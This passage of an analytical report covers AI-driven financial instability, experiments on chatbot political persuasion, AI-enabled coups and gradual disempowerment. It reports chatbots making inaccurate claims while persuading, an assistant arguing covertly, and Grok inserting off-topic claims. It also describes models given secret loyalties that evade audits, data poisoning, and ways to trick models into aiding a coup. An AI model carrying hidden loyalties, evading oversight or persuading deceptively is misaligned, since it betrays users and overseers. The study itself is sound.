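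Surveys can overstate how worried financiers are about AI trading. In the Federal Reserve's latest survey, 87% of contacts named AI as a salient risk to the financial system, but Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) says they pointed to cyberattacks, complex financing and disappointing AI profits. Much of the worry is about the money companies raise to build AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls that financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that share prices depend on very ambitious expectations of profit.

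AI shares and bonds could collapse for this reason even if people made every trade by hand. The two dangers could combine, because similar trading systems would react together to news of such a collapse. They still need different remedies, since making trading programs more varied would not help a data centre's owner repay a loan.

### Halts and rival strategies

The 2010 pause lasted only five seconds, but that was enough for buyers to return. US exchanges have since adopted stronger rules, under which a 7% fall in the S&P 500 normally stops share trading for 15 minutes. This happened on four days in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, and trading resumed each time.

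Trading halts work less well when prices depend on each other. On 24 August 2015, exchanges halted trading in individual US shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder to value funds that held those shares. Dealers trade most government bonds and currencies directly with one another, so no single exchange can stop those markets. Breeden suggests looking into market-wide guardrails, such as kill switches for faulty AI models. A halt helps mainly by giving people with other views time to step in. Even a long halt gives limited protection if the same models produce the same sell orders when trading resumes.

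Competition is a reason to expect some traders to act differently from the rest. A strategy that everyone uses earns little, so firms try to find their own data and methods, and they can give the same AI model different instructions. But a firm may think its strategy is unusual when it isn't. In August 2007, many hedge funds that traded by mathematical rules lost heavily within days because they had independently bought similar shares and then sold them at the same time. Each fund had a strong incentive to be different but could not see what the others held.

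### When prices do not bounce back

A fall that reverses within minutes mostly transfers money from those who sold at the bottom to those who bought. Even a much larger crash does not always damage the wider economy. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost almost 23% in one day, partly because many large investors followed similar programs that sold as prices fell. The Federal Reserve supplied banks with money, and no recession followed.

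Borrowing makes lasting harm much more likely. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of bonds, bought with $10 million of its own money and $90 million of loans. If the bonds lose 5%, they are worth $95 million, and only $5 million of that is the fund's own money. If its lenders require it to fund a tenth of its holdings with its own money, it can keep only $50 million of bonds and has to sell $45 million, nearly half. Those sales push the price down further, and other funds with similar holdings have to sell too.

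The Bank of England reports that hedge funds with large debts follow similar strategies in several countries' government bond markets. It says their sales contributed to a recent rise in French borrowing costs, although the effects on other markets were limited. In a severe crisis, such sales could also hurt the banks that lend to the funds. Banks that suffer large losses lend less to households and businesses, and the market crash then leads to job losses.

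Barr warned that AI agents could also accelerate bank runs by acting quickly for ordinary customers. Even without agents, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day in March 2023. A bank cannot turn its long-term loans into cash within hours, so even a sound bank can fail if enough customers leave at once. Deposit insurance removes most people's reason to flee a weak bank, but an agent that moves savings whenever another bank pays slightly more interest would move insured deposits too.

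## Mass persuasion: experiments on changing political views

A chatbot can discuss politics with millions of people at once and answer each person's objections, which no human campaign has had the staff to do. A party, a foreign government or the owner of a popular chatbot might use this ability to swing elections or mislead a whole society. Researchers have tested the first step, changing someone's mind in a conversation, more than 100,000 times, but they know much less about the later steps.

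### Nine minutes with a chatbot

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments, in which 42,357 adults in the UK took part a total of 76,977 times. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rated their agreement again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the researchers instructed the models to argue for one side.

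On average, the conversations moved people 9.4 points further than the control group moved. Reading a 200-word message written by a model moved people six to seven points, and talking to the same model moved them 41% to 52% further. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The researchers also varied the models and their instructions to find out what made them persuasive.

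| Change | Points added to the shift |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer GPT-4o of the same size, which OpenAI had trained differently | 3.5 |
| A scoring program that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Tailoring to the person's views and background | 0.4 |

Tailoring messages to individuals, which many people feared after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, added little persuasive effect. The scoring program made a small open model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so safeguards on the largest models would not stop a group with a modest budget from gaining this ability.

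The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and each extra claim was associated with a shift of about 0.3 points. But their claims became less accurate as they became more persuasive. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of settings moved people 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points if they had disagreed at first. About 30% of the claims made under those settings were inaccurate, nearly twice the usual share.

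The false claims were probably a by-product, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author, said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that a model starts "making up claims" when it runs out of accurate evidence.

### Real candidates and newer models

Rand and other colleagues ran similar experiments before three national elections. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris in 2024 moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

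The largest shift came among about 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs with a chatbot. People who knew less about politics were also easier to persuade. Chatbots therefore seem to have the most influence where opinions are least settled, and voters in a US presidential race are hard for them to persuade.

Newer models are more persuasive relative to ordinary campaigning than earlier ones. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with real campaign advertisements and found no clear difference. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven later models on 19,145 people. On one immigration question, four of these models raised support by about 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a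 video advertisement. Some of this advantage may come from people spending longer with the chatbot than with the advertisement, which lasted a minute at most.

Chen and colleagues only partly confirmed the finding about facts. In their first experiment, telling the models to use information made little difference for three of the four, and it reduced GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from about 17 points to 13.

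*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI models with professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the models moved people about five points further than these experts did.

### From a survey answer to a vote

A shift on a 100-point scale measures a change in support, not the share of voters who change sides. Someone whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 24 will probably still vote for Trump.

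However, conversations with AI can lead people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people in the UK to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking to a persuasive model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause. A campaign might therefore gain more by using AI to get its own supporters to vote than to convert opponents, though signing a petition takes much less effort than voting.

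Outside an experiment, persuasion also depends on people being willing to take part in the conversation. The participants in these studies were paid to do so, and those in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out. Campaigns can start conversations themselves, and CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that some US campaigns are trying this by text message, though voters can ignore the texts.

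In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's political views while they used it for their own purposes. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT, which 3,160 US voters used for four weeks before the test began. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. At the end, another group had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

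The single open conversation shifted support for a specific payment by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted it by one point. The one-point shift could be due to chance, although a finer scale based on three questions did show a small effect.

The assistant rarely had a chance to mention basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage relevant conversations. When it did, it usually wrote only a few sentences. Velez and colleagues estimate that people who received the argument changed their views about a fifth as much as those who had the open conversation. Users also rated the covert assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

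Rival messages weaken the effect further. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found in an experiment with 2,144 Americans that a short warning about ChatGPT's political bias made it less persuasive. An opposing campaign could easily spread such warnings or use its own chatbot.

A simple product combines several of these limits:

change in a candidate's vote share = shift among the people reached × share of voters reached × share of the shift that lasts until election day

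In a race between two candidates, each voter who switches from one to the other changes the gap between them by two votes. In the invented example below, a candidate is about to lose an election by one percentage point.

| Invented example | Shift among people reached | Voters reached | Share that lasts | Change in vote share | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign chatbot with few users | 10 points | 2% | 40% | 0.08 points | 0.16 points |
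| The same chatbot with many users | 10 points | 20% | 40% | 0.8 points | 1.6 points |
| Popular assistant that argues covertly | 1 point | 30% | 100% | 0.3 points | 0.6 points |

Only the second case reverses the result, and it requires a fifth of all voters to have a long political conversation with a campaign's chatbot. The third case uses the one-point estimate from Velez and colleagues, an average that already includes users who never saw the argument. In this case, all of the shift lasts because the assistant keeps arguing until election day. The shift is too small to reverse the one-point gap but would reverse a half-point gap. A rival party could answer a campaign chatbot with its own, but it could not easily match a popular assistant.

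Some elections are far closer. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the US presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million. Even the first case would have been enough to change that result, but so would many ordinary events, and nobody could have known in advance that the margin would be so small. Changing one result is not in itself a high-stakes impact, because voters can remove a government at the next election. The damage would last if the winner used office to prevent a fair vote, or if much of the public stopped accepting election results.

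### Accounts that imitate a public

False accounts can influence people who never choose to talk to a chatbot. People judge what others think partly from what they read online, so an operator with thousands of convincing accounts could make a rare opinion look common. Suppose 100 real people comment on a proposal and 20 support it. If an operator adds 60 false supporters, half of the 160 comments will be favourable. Readers may then keep their objections to themselves, and politicians may change their policy, without anyone having been persuaded by an argument.

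Operators have used false accounts for years, but they needed staff to write the posts and answer replies. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, notes that AI agents could drastically cut the cost of deceptive campaigns. In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced action against 968 accounts on the social network X that Russian operators had created with the help of AI. Many of the accounts posed as Americans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites reports that covert operations now use AI to hold text conversations with the public, and evidence that AI writes a growing share of social media posts.

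These observations show that the accounts exist, but not that they changed what a population believed or did. An operator also needs an audience, which new accounts lack, and platforms can look for groups of accounts that act together. AI may make these groups harder to detect by making it easier to vary the wording and timing of posts. The known cases are also a biased sample, since the most successful operation might be one nobody has noticed.

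### Influence through a few assistants

The owner of a popular assistant already has an audience. About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users use them to search for information, according to a survey cited by McQue (2026) in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. McQue reports that chatbots have recommended candidates and given voters wrong information about voting.

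In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed almost at once because the claims were out of place. A chatbot that only slanted its choice of sources or examples would be harder to catch.

Outsiders can influence an assistant without breaking into the company's systems, because it draws on websites that anyone can write. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) summarises a Politico magazine article in which two news researchers argue that leading chatbots present partisan websites' talking points as neutral news. Velez and colleagues did not test the effects of biased sources, but they think these could be larger than the effects of their assistant's brief arguments.

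Newspapers and broadcasters often have different slants. If most people relied on the same two or three assistants, the assistants' errors would not cancel out, just as errors do not cancel out among trading programs that share a model. This could matter more for questions people ask assistants constantly, such as whether a product is safe, than for elections. Velez and colleagues report that Anthropic found elections or voting came up in only about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, five weeks before the midterms. About one conversation in 10,000 included a request for a voting recommendation.

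Companies have commercial reasons to avoid a scandal, and Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes how the company measures and tries to prevent political bias. Outsiders can also check assistants by regularly asking them the same questions and comparing the answers. This works well for detecting a change that affects everyone, like Grok's, but less well if an assistant remembers its users and treats them differently, because an auditor using a test account would not see the answers that a particular group of voters gets.

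### Whether past propaganda is a good guide

Sceptics have decades of evidence that political persuasion usually achieves little. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) gives a realistic estimate of political advertising's effect on vote choices as less than one percentage point. Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter reached many Americans, but political scientists who linked survey answers to Twitter data found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and that exposure had no meaningful relationship with changes in political views or voting.

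AI has not visibly changed this pattern. Tadepalli finds no evidence that AI persuasion is working outside experiments, and Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks the advantage probably does not carry over outside the lab. The lack of observed effects is good evidence against very large ones, but weaker evidence against a shift of half a point, which would be hard to separate from everything else that happens in an election.

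The main reply is that past campaigns could not afford a long conversation with each voter. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that friends and partners probably influence people far more than advertising does, and that AI could have a very large effect if people spend a lot of time with it. Conversations with a model cost very little, but reaching voters still costs money. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) cites an estimate of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving would help a campaign but not transform it. Simon argues that getting people's attention is the harder problem.

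The eight-week experiment counts against the simplest version of the reply, because participants had cheap individual conversations throughout and their views barely changed. It is a weaker test of the version about friends. The assistant was told to be restrained and argued about only one policy, and participants had known it for only a month when it started arguing. Nobody has published a comparable experiment with an assistant that people have confided in for years, where the effects should be largest if the reply is right.

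## Seizure of power: the argument about AI-enabled coups

Voters can remove a government that misled them, unless it stops them from voting. In a coup, a small group takes control of the state illegally, usually with the help of soldiers. In a self-coup, a leader already in office uses force or threats against parliament or the courts to keep or expand their power. Both have always needed many people to pass on orders, occupy buildings and arrest opponents, and some of those people may refuse.

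In *AI-enabled coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought in 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check, because a leader would no longer need the support of soldiers, officials and experts if machines could do their work. They name three risk factors: AI systems made loyal to one leader, loyalties hidden in systems that others trust, and a small group's exclusive access to the strongest capabilities.

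The full argument concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. But AI could matter long before it can replace everyone a coup needs, because weaker systems could replace some of them. Suppose a plan depends on 20 people, and each has an independent 90% chance of obeying. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If AI replaces 15 of them, the chance that the remaining five obey is 0.9^5, or about 59%. This calculation leaves out that real plotters choose people they trust and can sometimes work around a refusal, and that people who see others refuse may refuse too.

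Nobody is known to have attempted a coup this way. The evidence comes from past coups, laboratory experiments and what governments already do with AI.

### Six hours in Seoul

At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament and the National Election Commission. Parliament could demand an end to martial law with the votes of 151 of its 300 members, so the troops had to stop members from meeting.

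*The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes people who refused orders or stalled that night. The last column of the table compares their roles with what AI can do at the end of 2026.

| Order | Response | Could AI take over this role now? |
|---|---|---|
| Let military helicopters cross Seoul's airspace | A colonel refused three times | Yes, if the army let software grant clearance |
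| Seize the election commission's servers | All seven members of a military legal office objected | Partly. A model can write a legal opinion, but people may not accept it |
| Help find and arrest people on a list | The police chief and a deputy intelligence chief did not cooperate | Partly. Software can help find people, but not arrest them |
| Bring lawmakers out of parliament | A colonel told his troops to wait across the river | No |
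| Disperse the crowd | Soldiers avoided violence | No |

The effect of the helicopter refusals is the easiest to measure. Won estimates that they delayed the troops by 40 minutes. The helicopters landed at 23:40 and parliament voted at 01:02, so the troops had 82 minutes to prevent the vote instead of about two hours. All 190 lawmakers who voted opposed martial law, and the vote would have failed if the troops had kept 40 of them out.

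Refusals were one reason the self-coup failed, but perhaps not the main one. The German research institute GIGA (2025) gives most of the credit to opposition parties and ordinary citizens, who rushed to parliament and physically blocked the soldiers. It finds that significant parts of the deployed units obeyed orders, and troops took the election commission's buildings. *South Korea's Impeachment Tests* (Kwak, 2025) lists the troops' hesitation as one cause, alongside the actions of citizens, opposition lawmakers and the members of Yoon's own party who voted with the opposition. Georgetown Security Studies Review cites reports that put more weight on refusals, especially in the lower ranks.

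These causes are hard to separate, because an unarmed crowd can block armed soldiers only if the soldiers are unwilling to hurt people. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed in a similar way. Nearly all the senior commanders obeyed the order to send tanks into Moscow, but they balked at attacking the crowds around the Russian parliament building. In both countries, many people were willing to take part in a coup as long as they did not have to kill anyone, and present AI cannot do the killing for them.

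The South Korean case supports Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's argument in another way. Yoon had given key security posts to men from his old high school, and some commanders had discussed the plan with him or his defence minister for months. Their loyalty mostly held, but the colonels and soldiers below them did not share it. A chain of command made of AI systems could be equally loyal at every level.

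People also have to think about what will happen to them if a coup fails. A court sentenced former South Korean president Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection (Connor, 2026), and he has appealed (Michigan Public, 2026). Fear of prison gives an officer a selfish reason to stall that software lacks.

### Systems loyal to one leader

An AI-enabled coup could begin with ordinary decisions. A government brings AI into its ministries and armed forces to save money and act faster. The designers make the systems obey the head of state, because a weapon that can refuse orders seems dangerous in wartime. Over the years, the systems take over communications, logistics, surveillance and guard duty. A leader about to lose office then orders them to keep parliament closed, without going through officers who could delay the order.

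AI can already do some of the office work, such as drafting orders and sorting intelligence. The US military has confirmed using advanced AI tools in the war against Iran but says humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

AI has replaced the most labour in surveillance. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people in 1989, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and relied on even more informants. Cameras and software can now do much of that watching. *AI-tocracy* (Martin Beraja and colleagues, 2023) found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest and that these purchases reduced later unrest. This is evidence that AI can help a government keep power, though human police still act on the software's results.

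Agents that can run a whole office without supervision are starting to appear. Robots that can occupy a building, arrest people and control a crowd do not yet exist. No army would currently let such robots act without a human commander, but a government could drop that requirement faster than engineers could build the robots.

### Loyalties hidden in trusted systems

A hidden loyalty in an AI model could give a leader personal control of the army's software without the alarm that openly demanding it would cause. An executive, an engineer or a foreign spy secretly trains the model to serve one person, whom researchers call the principal. The model behaves normally in tests, so governments and companies adopt it. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes the worst version, in which such models take over AI research, pass the loyalty on to their successors and finally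 seize power for the principal.

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, want AI researchers to prioritize the danger of secret loyalties. As Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains, Kwon and colleagues place these loyalties on two scales, one for how wide a range of situations activates the loyalty and one for how far the model chooses its own actions. A model that approves any payment containing a certain code word would be narrow on both scales, while one that constantly looked for ways to help whoever it was secretly loyal to would be broad on both.

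According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave open-weight Qwen models narrow loyalties in an experiment, training them to favour a principal under specific conditions. Auditors with realistic access, who could test the models' behaviour but not look inside them, could not distinguish them from ordinary models. Asking a model directly never revealed its loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind to look for. Other experiments have shown that outsiders can plant material in a model's training data at modest cost, and that hidden behaviour can survive safety training.

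A model in public use has behaved in a related way, though with no known plot behind it. In July 2025 users noticed that xAI's chatbot Grok searched for the opinions of Elon Musk, the company's owner, before answering some political questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model having information about who had made it. Users could easily spot the behaviour because the searches were visible to them.

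As far as anyone outside the laboratories knows, no AI model has a broad secret loyalty. A reply in the online discussion of *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* stresses that a model that subtly favours someone is very different from one that reasons strategically on that person's behalf. A narrow loyalty is easier to hide, but the plotter has to foresee the decisive moment and get the trigger to the model. A broad loyalty can adapt to events, but auditors have more chances to notice it because it affects the model's behaviour in many more situations.

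### Exclusive access to the strongest models

In the third chain, a company builds a model far more capable than any outside the company. A few senior people restrict access to it, remove the safeguards from their own copies, and use thousands of these copies to find flaws in government networks, plan a political strategy and design weapons. A group doing this today would have to hire hundreds of specialists, any of whom might resign or talk to a journalist. With AI, most of the work could stay secret until the group was too powerful to stop.

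AI companies already have stronger models than the ones they sell. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the encryption weaknesses they found while testing such models, but a group that wanted power could have kept those weaknesses secret. Large-scale hacking by AI agents is emerging. No company is known to have a lead that would let it overpower a state, though faster AI research could widen the gap between the leader and its rivals.

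A company also lacks soldiers and legal authority, so its executives would need far more from AI than a president would. The most dangerous case may therefore be a head of government with exclusive access to the AI, who already commands an army and could cite national security to justify secrecy.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 tested whether an AI company can refuse a government's demands. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 that forbade using Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

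On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened either to invoke a law that would treat the company as essential to national security or to declare it a risk to the military's supply chain, according to the law firm Wiley (*Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, Wiley Connect). Anthropic refused. In March the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products within 180 days.

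Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

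The government's supporters also argue that a private company should not hold power over the military. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) says that depending on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses creates uncertainty for the military. After an earlier ruling in the case, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Voters did not elect Anthropic's executives, and a company that could switch off an army's software at will would itself be a danger to democracy.

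The case shows how weak a check one company's refusal can be, though nothing in it suggests that anyone was planning to seize power. OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*, so the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. A leader who depends on thousands of officers, each deciding whether to obey, can't replace them all at once, but one willing supplier may be enough if the same work depends on a few AI companies.

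The Pentagon considers Anthropic's limits unnecessary because laws and military policies already cover them. But a rule that allows every lawful use gives little protection while people still disagree about what is lawful. South Korea's constitution lets a president declare martial law in some emergencies, and Yoon claimed to be using that power to warn the opposition. *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* (2025), by the judge Eungi Hong, explains that the Constitutional Court unanimously rejected this defence. The court took four months to rule, but the officers in Seoul had only minutes to decide whether their orders were lawful.

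### Why soldiers still matter

For now, the best reason to doubt the argument is that coups need physical force, which depends on people. Armies use armed drones and some ground robots, but people operate most of them. Machines also need fuel and repairs, which technicians can refuse to provide.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reply that a plotter might need only a small force of machines, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out. This is true, but the people in the rest of the army still have to decide to stay out. The point about technicians is weaker than it looks, because a strike by mechanics might take days to stop a robot force, while the South Korean parliament voted about two and a half hours after martial law was declared.

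In the near term, then, AI could remove the people who slow a coup down, but the coup would still need people to carry it out. In Seoul, there would have been no argument over the airspace and no objections from the legal office, but the soldiers at parliament's doors would have been just as reluctant. It is impossible to know whether the soldiers alone would have been enough to stop the coup. According to GIGA, a less amateurish attempt might have succeeded even without AI.

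### When rivals have AI too

Several companies have models of similar strength, and open-weight models are not far behind. As long as the gap stays small, this is a good reason to worry less about one group having exclusive access. But it offers little protection against a president who controls the army's AI systems, because an opposition party with an equally good model would still not control any troops or weapons.

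Rivals might also turn a leader's own AI systems against that leader. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) describes research which found that attackers may have significant advantages, since they can plant hidden behaviour in a model by putting documents on the internet for it to learn from. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* raises the related risk of loss of control, because a leader who replaces human supporters with AI has nobody left to restrain the AI if it is misaligned.

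Both dangers give a cautious leader a reason not to rely on machines. But people who attempt coups often take extreme risks, and a leader who expects to go to prison after losing office may accept these too. The public would gain little if the AI or a foreign government took power instead.

### Machines that refuse

Audits could find hidden loyalties before a model reaches the army. The experiments with Qwen show that questioning a model from outside is not enough. Methods that examine a model's internal workings have recovered hidden objectives in some tests, but nobody knows how well they would work on a model trained to evade them. The auditors also need independence and access to the training records. If the head of an AI company or a government can choose the auditors, the audit will fail when the model is secretly loyal to that person.

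Audits don't help when a system's loyalty to the leader is official policy. That case requires rules about which orders a machine may obey. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, draws on the same history as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. It says that illegitimate seizures of power have needed many people's help, and that Claude should refuse to give such help, as a soldier or an official might.

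If this training worked reliably, AI could make the check stronger than it is now. When a colonel refuses to join a coup, the plotter can look for another who will, but every copy of a model would refuse. However, whoever controls the model can retrain every copy. A plotter could also lie to the model about the emergency or split the plan into tasks that look harmless. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent hesitated until another agent posted "GO".

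Letting machines refuse orders also conflicts with human control. A machine that always obeys is ideal for a coup, but one that decides for itself which orders are legitimate may refuse a proper order in a war. Armed forces face the same problem with soldiers, whom they train to obey lawful orders and refuse clearly illegal ones. But they have courts and long experience to help them judge a soldier's refusal, which they lack for machines.

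Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a plotter would have to corrupt more than one. This helps against hidden loyalties only if the systems can block one another, since otherwise a single corrupted system might be enough for a coup. Having several suppliers also makes it easier for a government to drop one that refuses a request, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

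## Gradual loss of human influence: the disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their governments and economies without anyone planning it. Companies, officials and consumers would each choose AI over human work because it was cheaper or better. Over time, most people would lose the means to influence what happened to them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could be an existential catastrophe, because the loss would be worldwide and permanent. It hasn't happened anywhere, so the evidence consists of historical comparisons and early data on jobs.

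### Why institutions serve people

The argument starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though often badly. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may do even more to keep them serving human interests.

About 60% of US economic output pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output. The two figures overlap because people spend their wages. Companies therefore have to pay people and sell them things they want. Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army, so even a dictator cannot mistreat everyone. Culture also depends on people, because an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them.

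AI could weaken all three kinds of dependence. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work that machines could not do. AI might eventually do almost any mental work, including the new jobs people would otherwise move to. Companies can copy it and run it day and night without paying the minimum wages and social security contributions required for human staff. A company that refuses to use it may lose customers to rivals that do. Students may also stop training for work they expect AI to take over, which would leave employers with fewer skilled people and another reason to automate.

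In the milder outcome, people grow richer but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people cannot afford necessities. Chin describes a similar chain of events, in which widespread use of AI pushes people out of paid work and leaves them unable to meet basic needs.

### From wages to taxes to votes

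Work gives people political influence partly through the taxes they pay. In the invented economy below, AI doubles total income while wages fall by a third. The government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20% throughout.

| Invented economy | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $60 billion | $40 billion |
| Profits | $40 billion | $160 billion |
| Tax from wages | $18 billion | $12 billion |
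| Tax from profits | $8 billion | $32 billion |
| Share of tax revenue that comes from wages | 69% | 27% |

The government now collects $44 billion instead of $26 billion, but it depends much less on workers. If half of them stopped working, the loss of wage taxes alone would cut its revenue by 14%, compared with 35% before. The real difference would be larger, because a strike also cuts profits when companies need workers to make anything. A government that depends less on workers has less reason to educate its people, keep them healthy or give way when they protest.

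Kulveit and colleagues support this last step with the example of rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. These states can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing ordinary people much, and they tend to be less responsive to the public. The comparison is suggestive, but oil alone does not determine how a state is governed. Several oil-rich autocracies were already autocracies before they found oil. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions can evidently survive a change in the source of a state's income.

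But Norway's government still needs Norwegians as workers, officials and soldiers, and AI might replace them in those roles too. Police officers and soldiers who can refuse orders protect the public against neglect as well as a deliberate seizure of power.

### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may not be able to rely on one system to correct another, such as the state regulating companies, because influence can also run the other way. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to shape laws and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers with AI could likewise spend some of that money opposing limits on AI, which would help them earn more.

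Whether such a loop gets out of hand depends on its strength. Suppose that losing one unit of economic influence costs people *a* units of political influence, and that losing one unit of political influence costs them *b* units of economic influence. An initial economic loss of one unit then grows to

1 + ab + (ab)² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − ab), if ab is less than 1.

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, the total loss is 1.25 units, so the loop adds only 0.25 units. With both at 0.9, the total is about 5.3. If ab is 1 or more, the loss continues until people have no influence left. Kulveit and colleagues show that each link is plausible but do not estimate its strength, so mutual reinforcement might mean a modest extra loss of influence or a total loss. Even if the loop is weak, continued automation could keep adding new losses.

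Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument includes only the feedback that makes things worse. People who see their position weakening may organise, vote for different leaders or refuse to use the technology, which would lower *a* and *b*. This objection has some historical support, since industrial workers won shorter hours and safer factories through strikes and political parties. But their strikes worked because factories needed them, and AI might remove that advantage.

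Jedlička's objection could still hold if resistance starts early enough. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, so they might resist while employers still need most workers. This makes a quiet loss of power less likely, but the future may not be peaceful, since Jedlička thinks the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict.

### One overwhelming event or many smaller ones

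Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is a single abrupt, overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources to pursue a badly chosen goal. An accumulative catastrophe builds up through many less severe harms, which weaken a society until a shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from.

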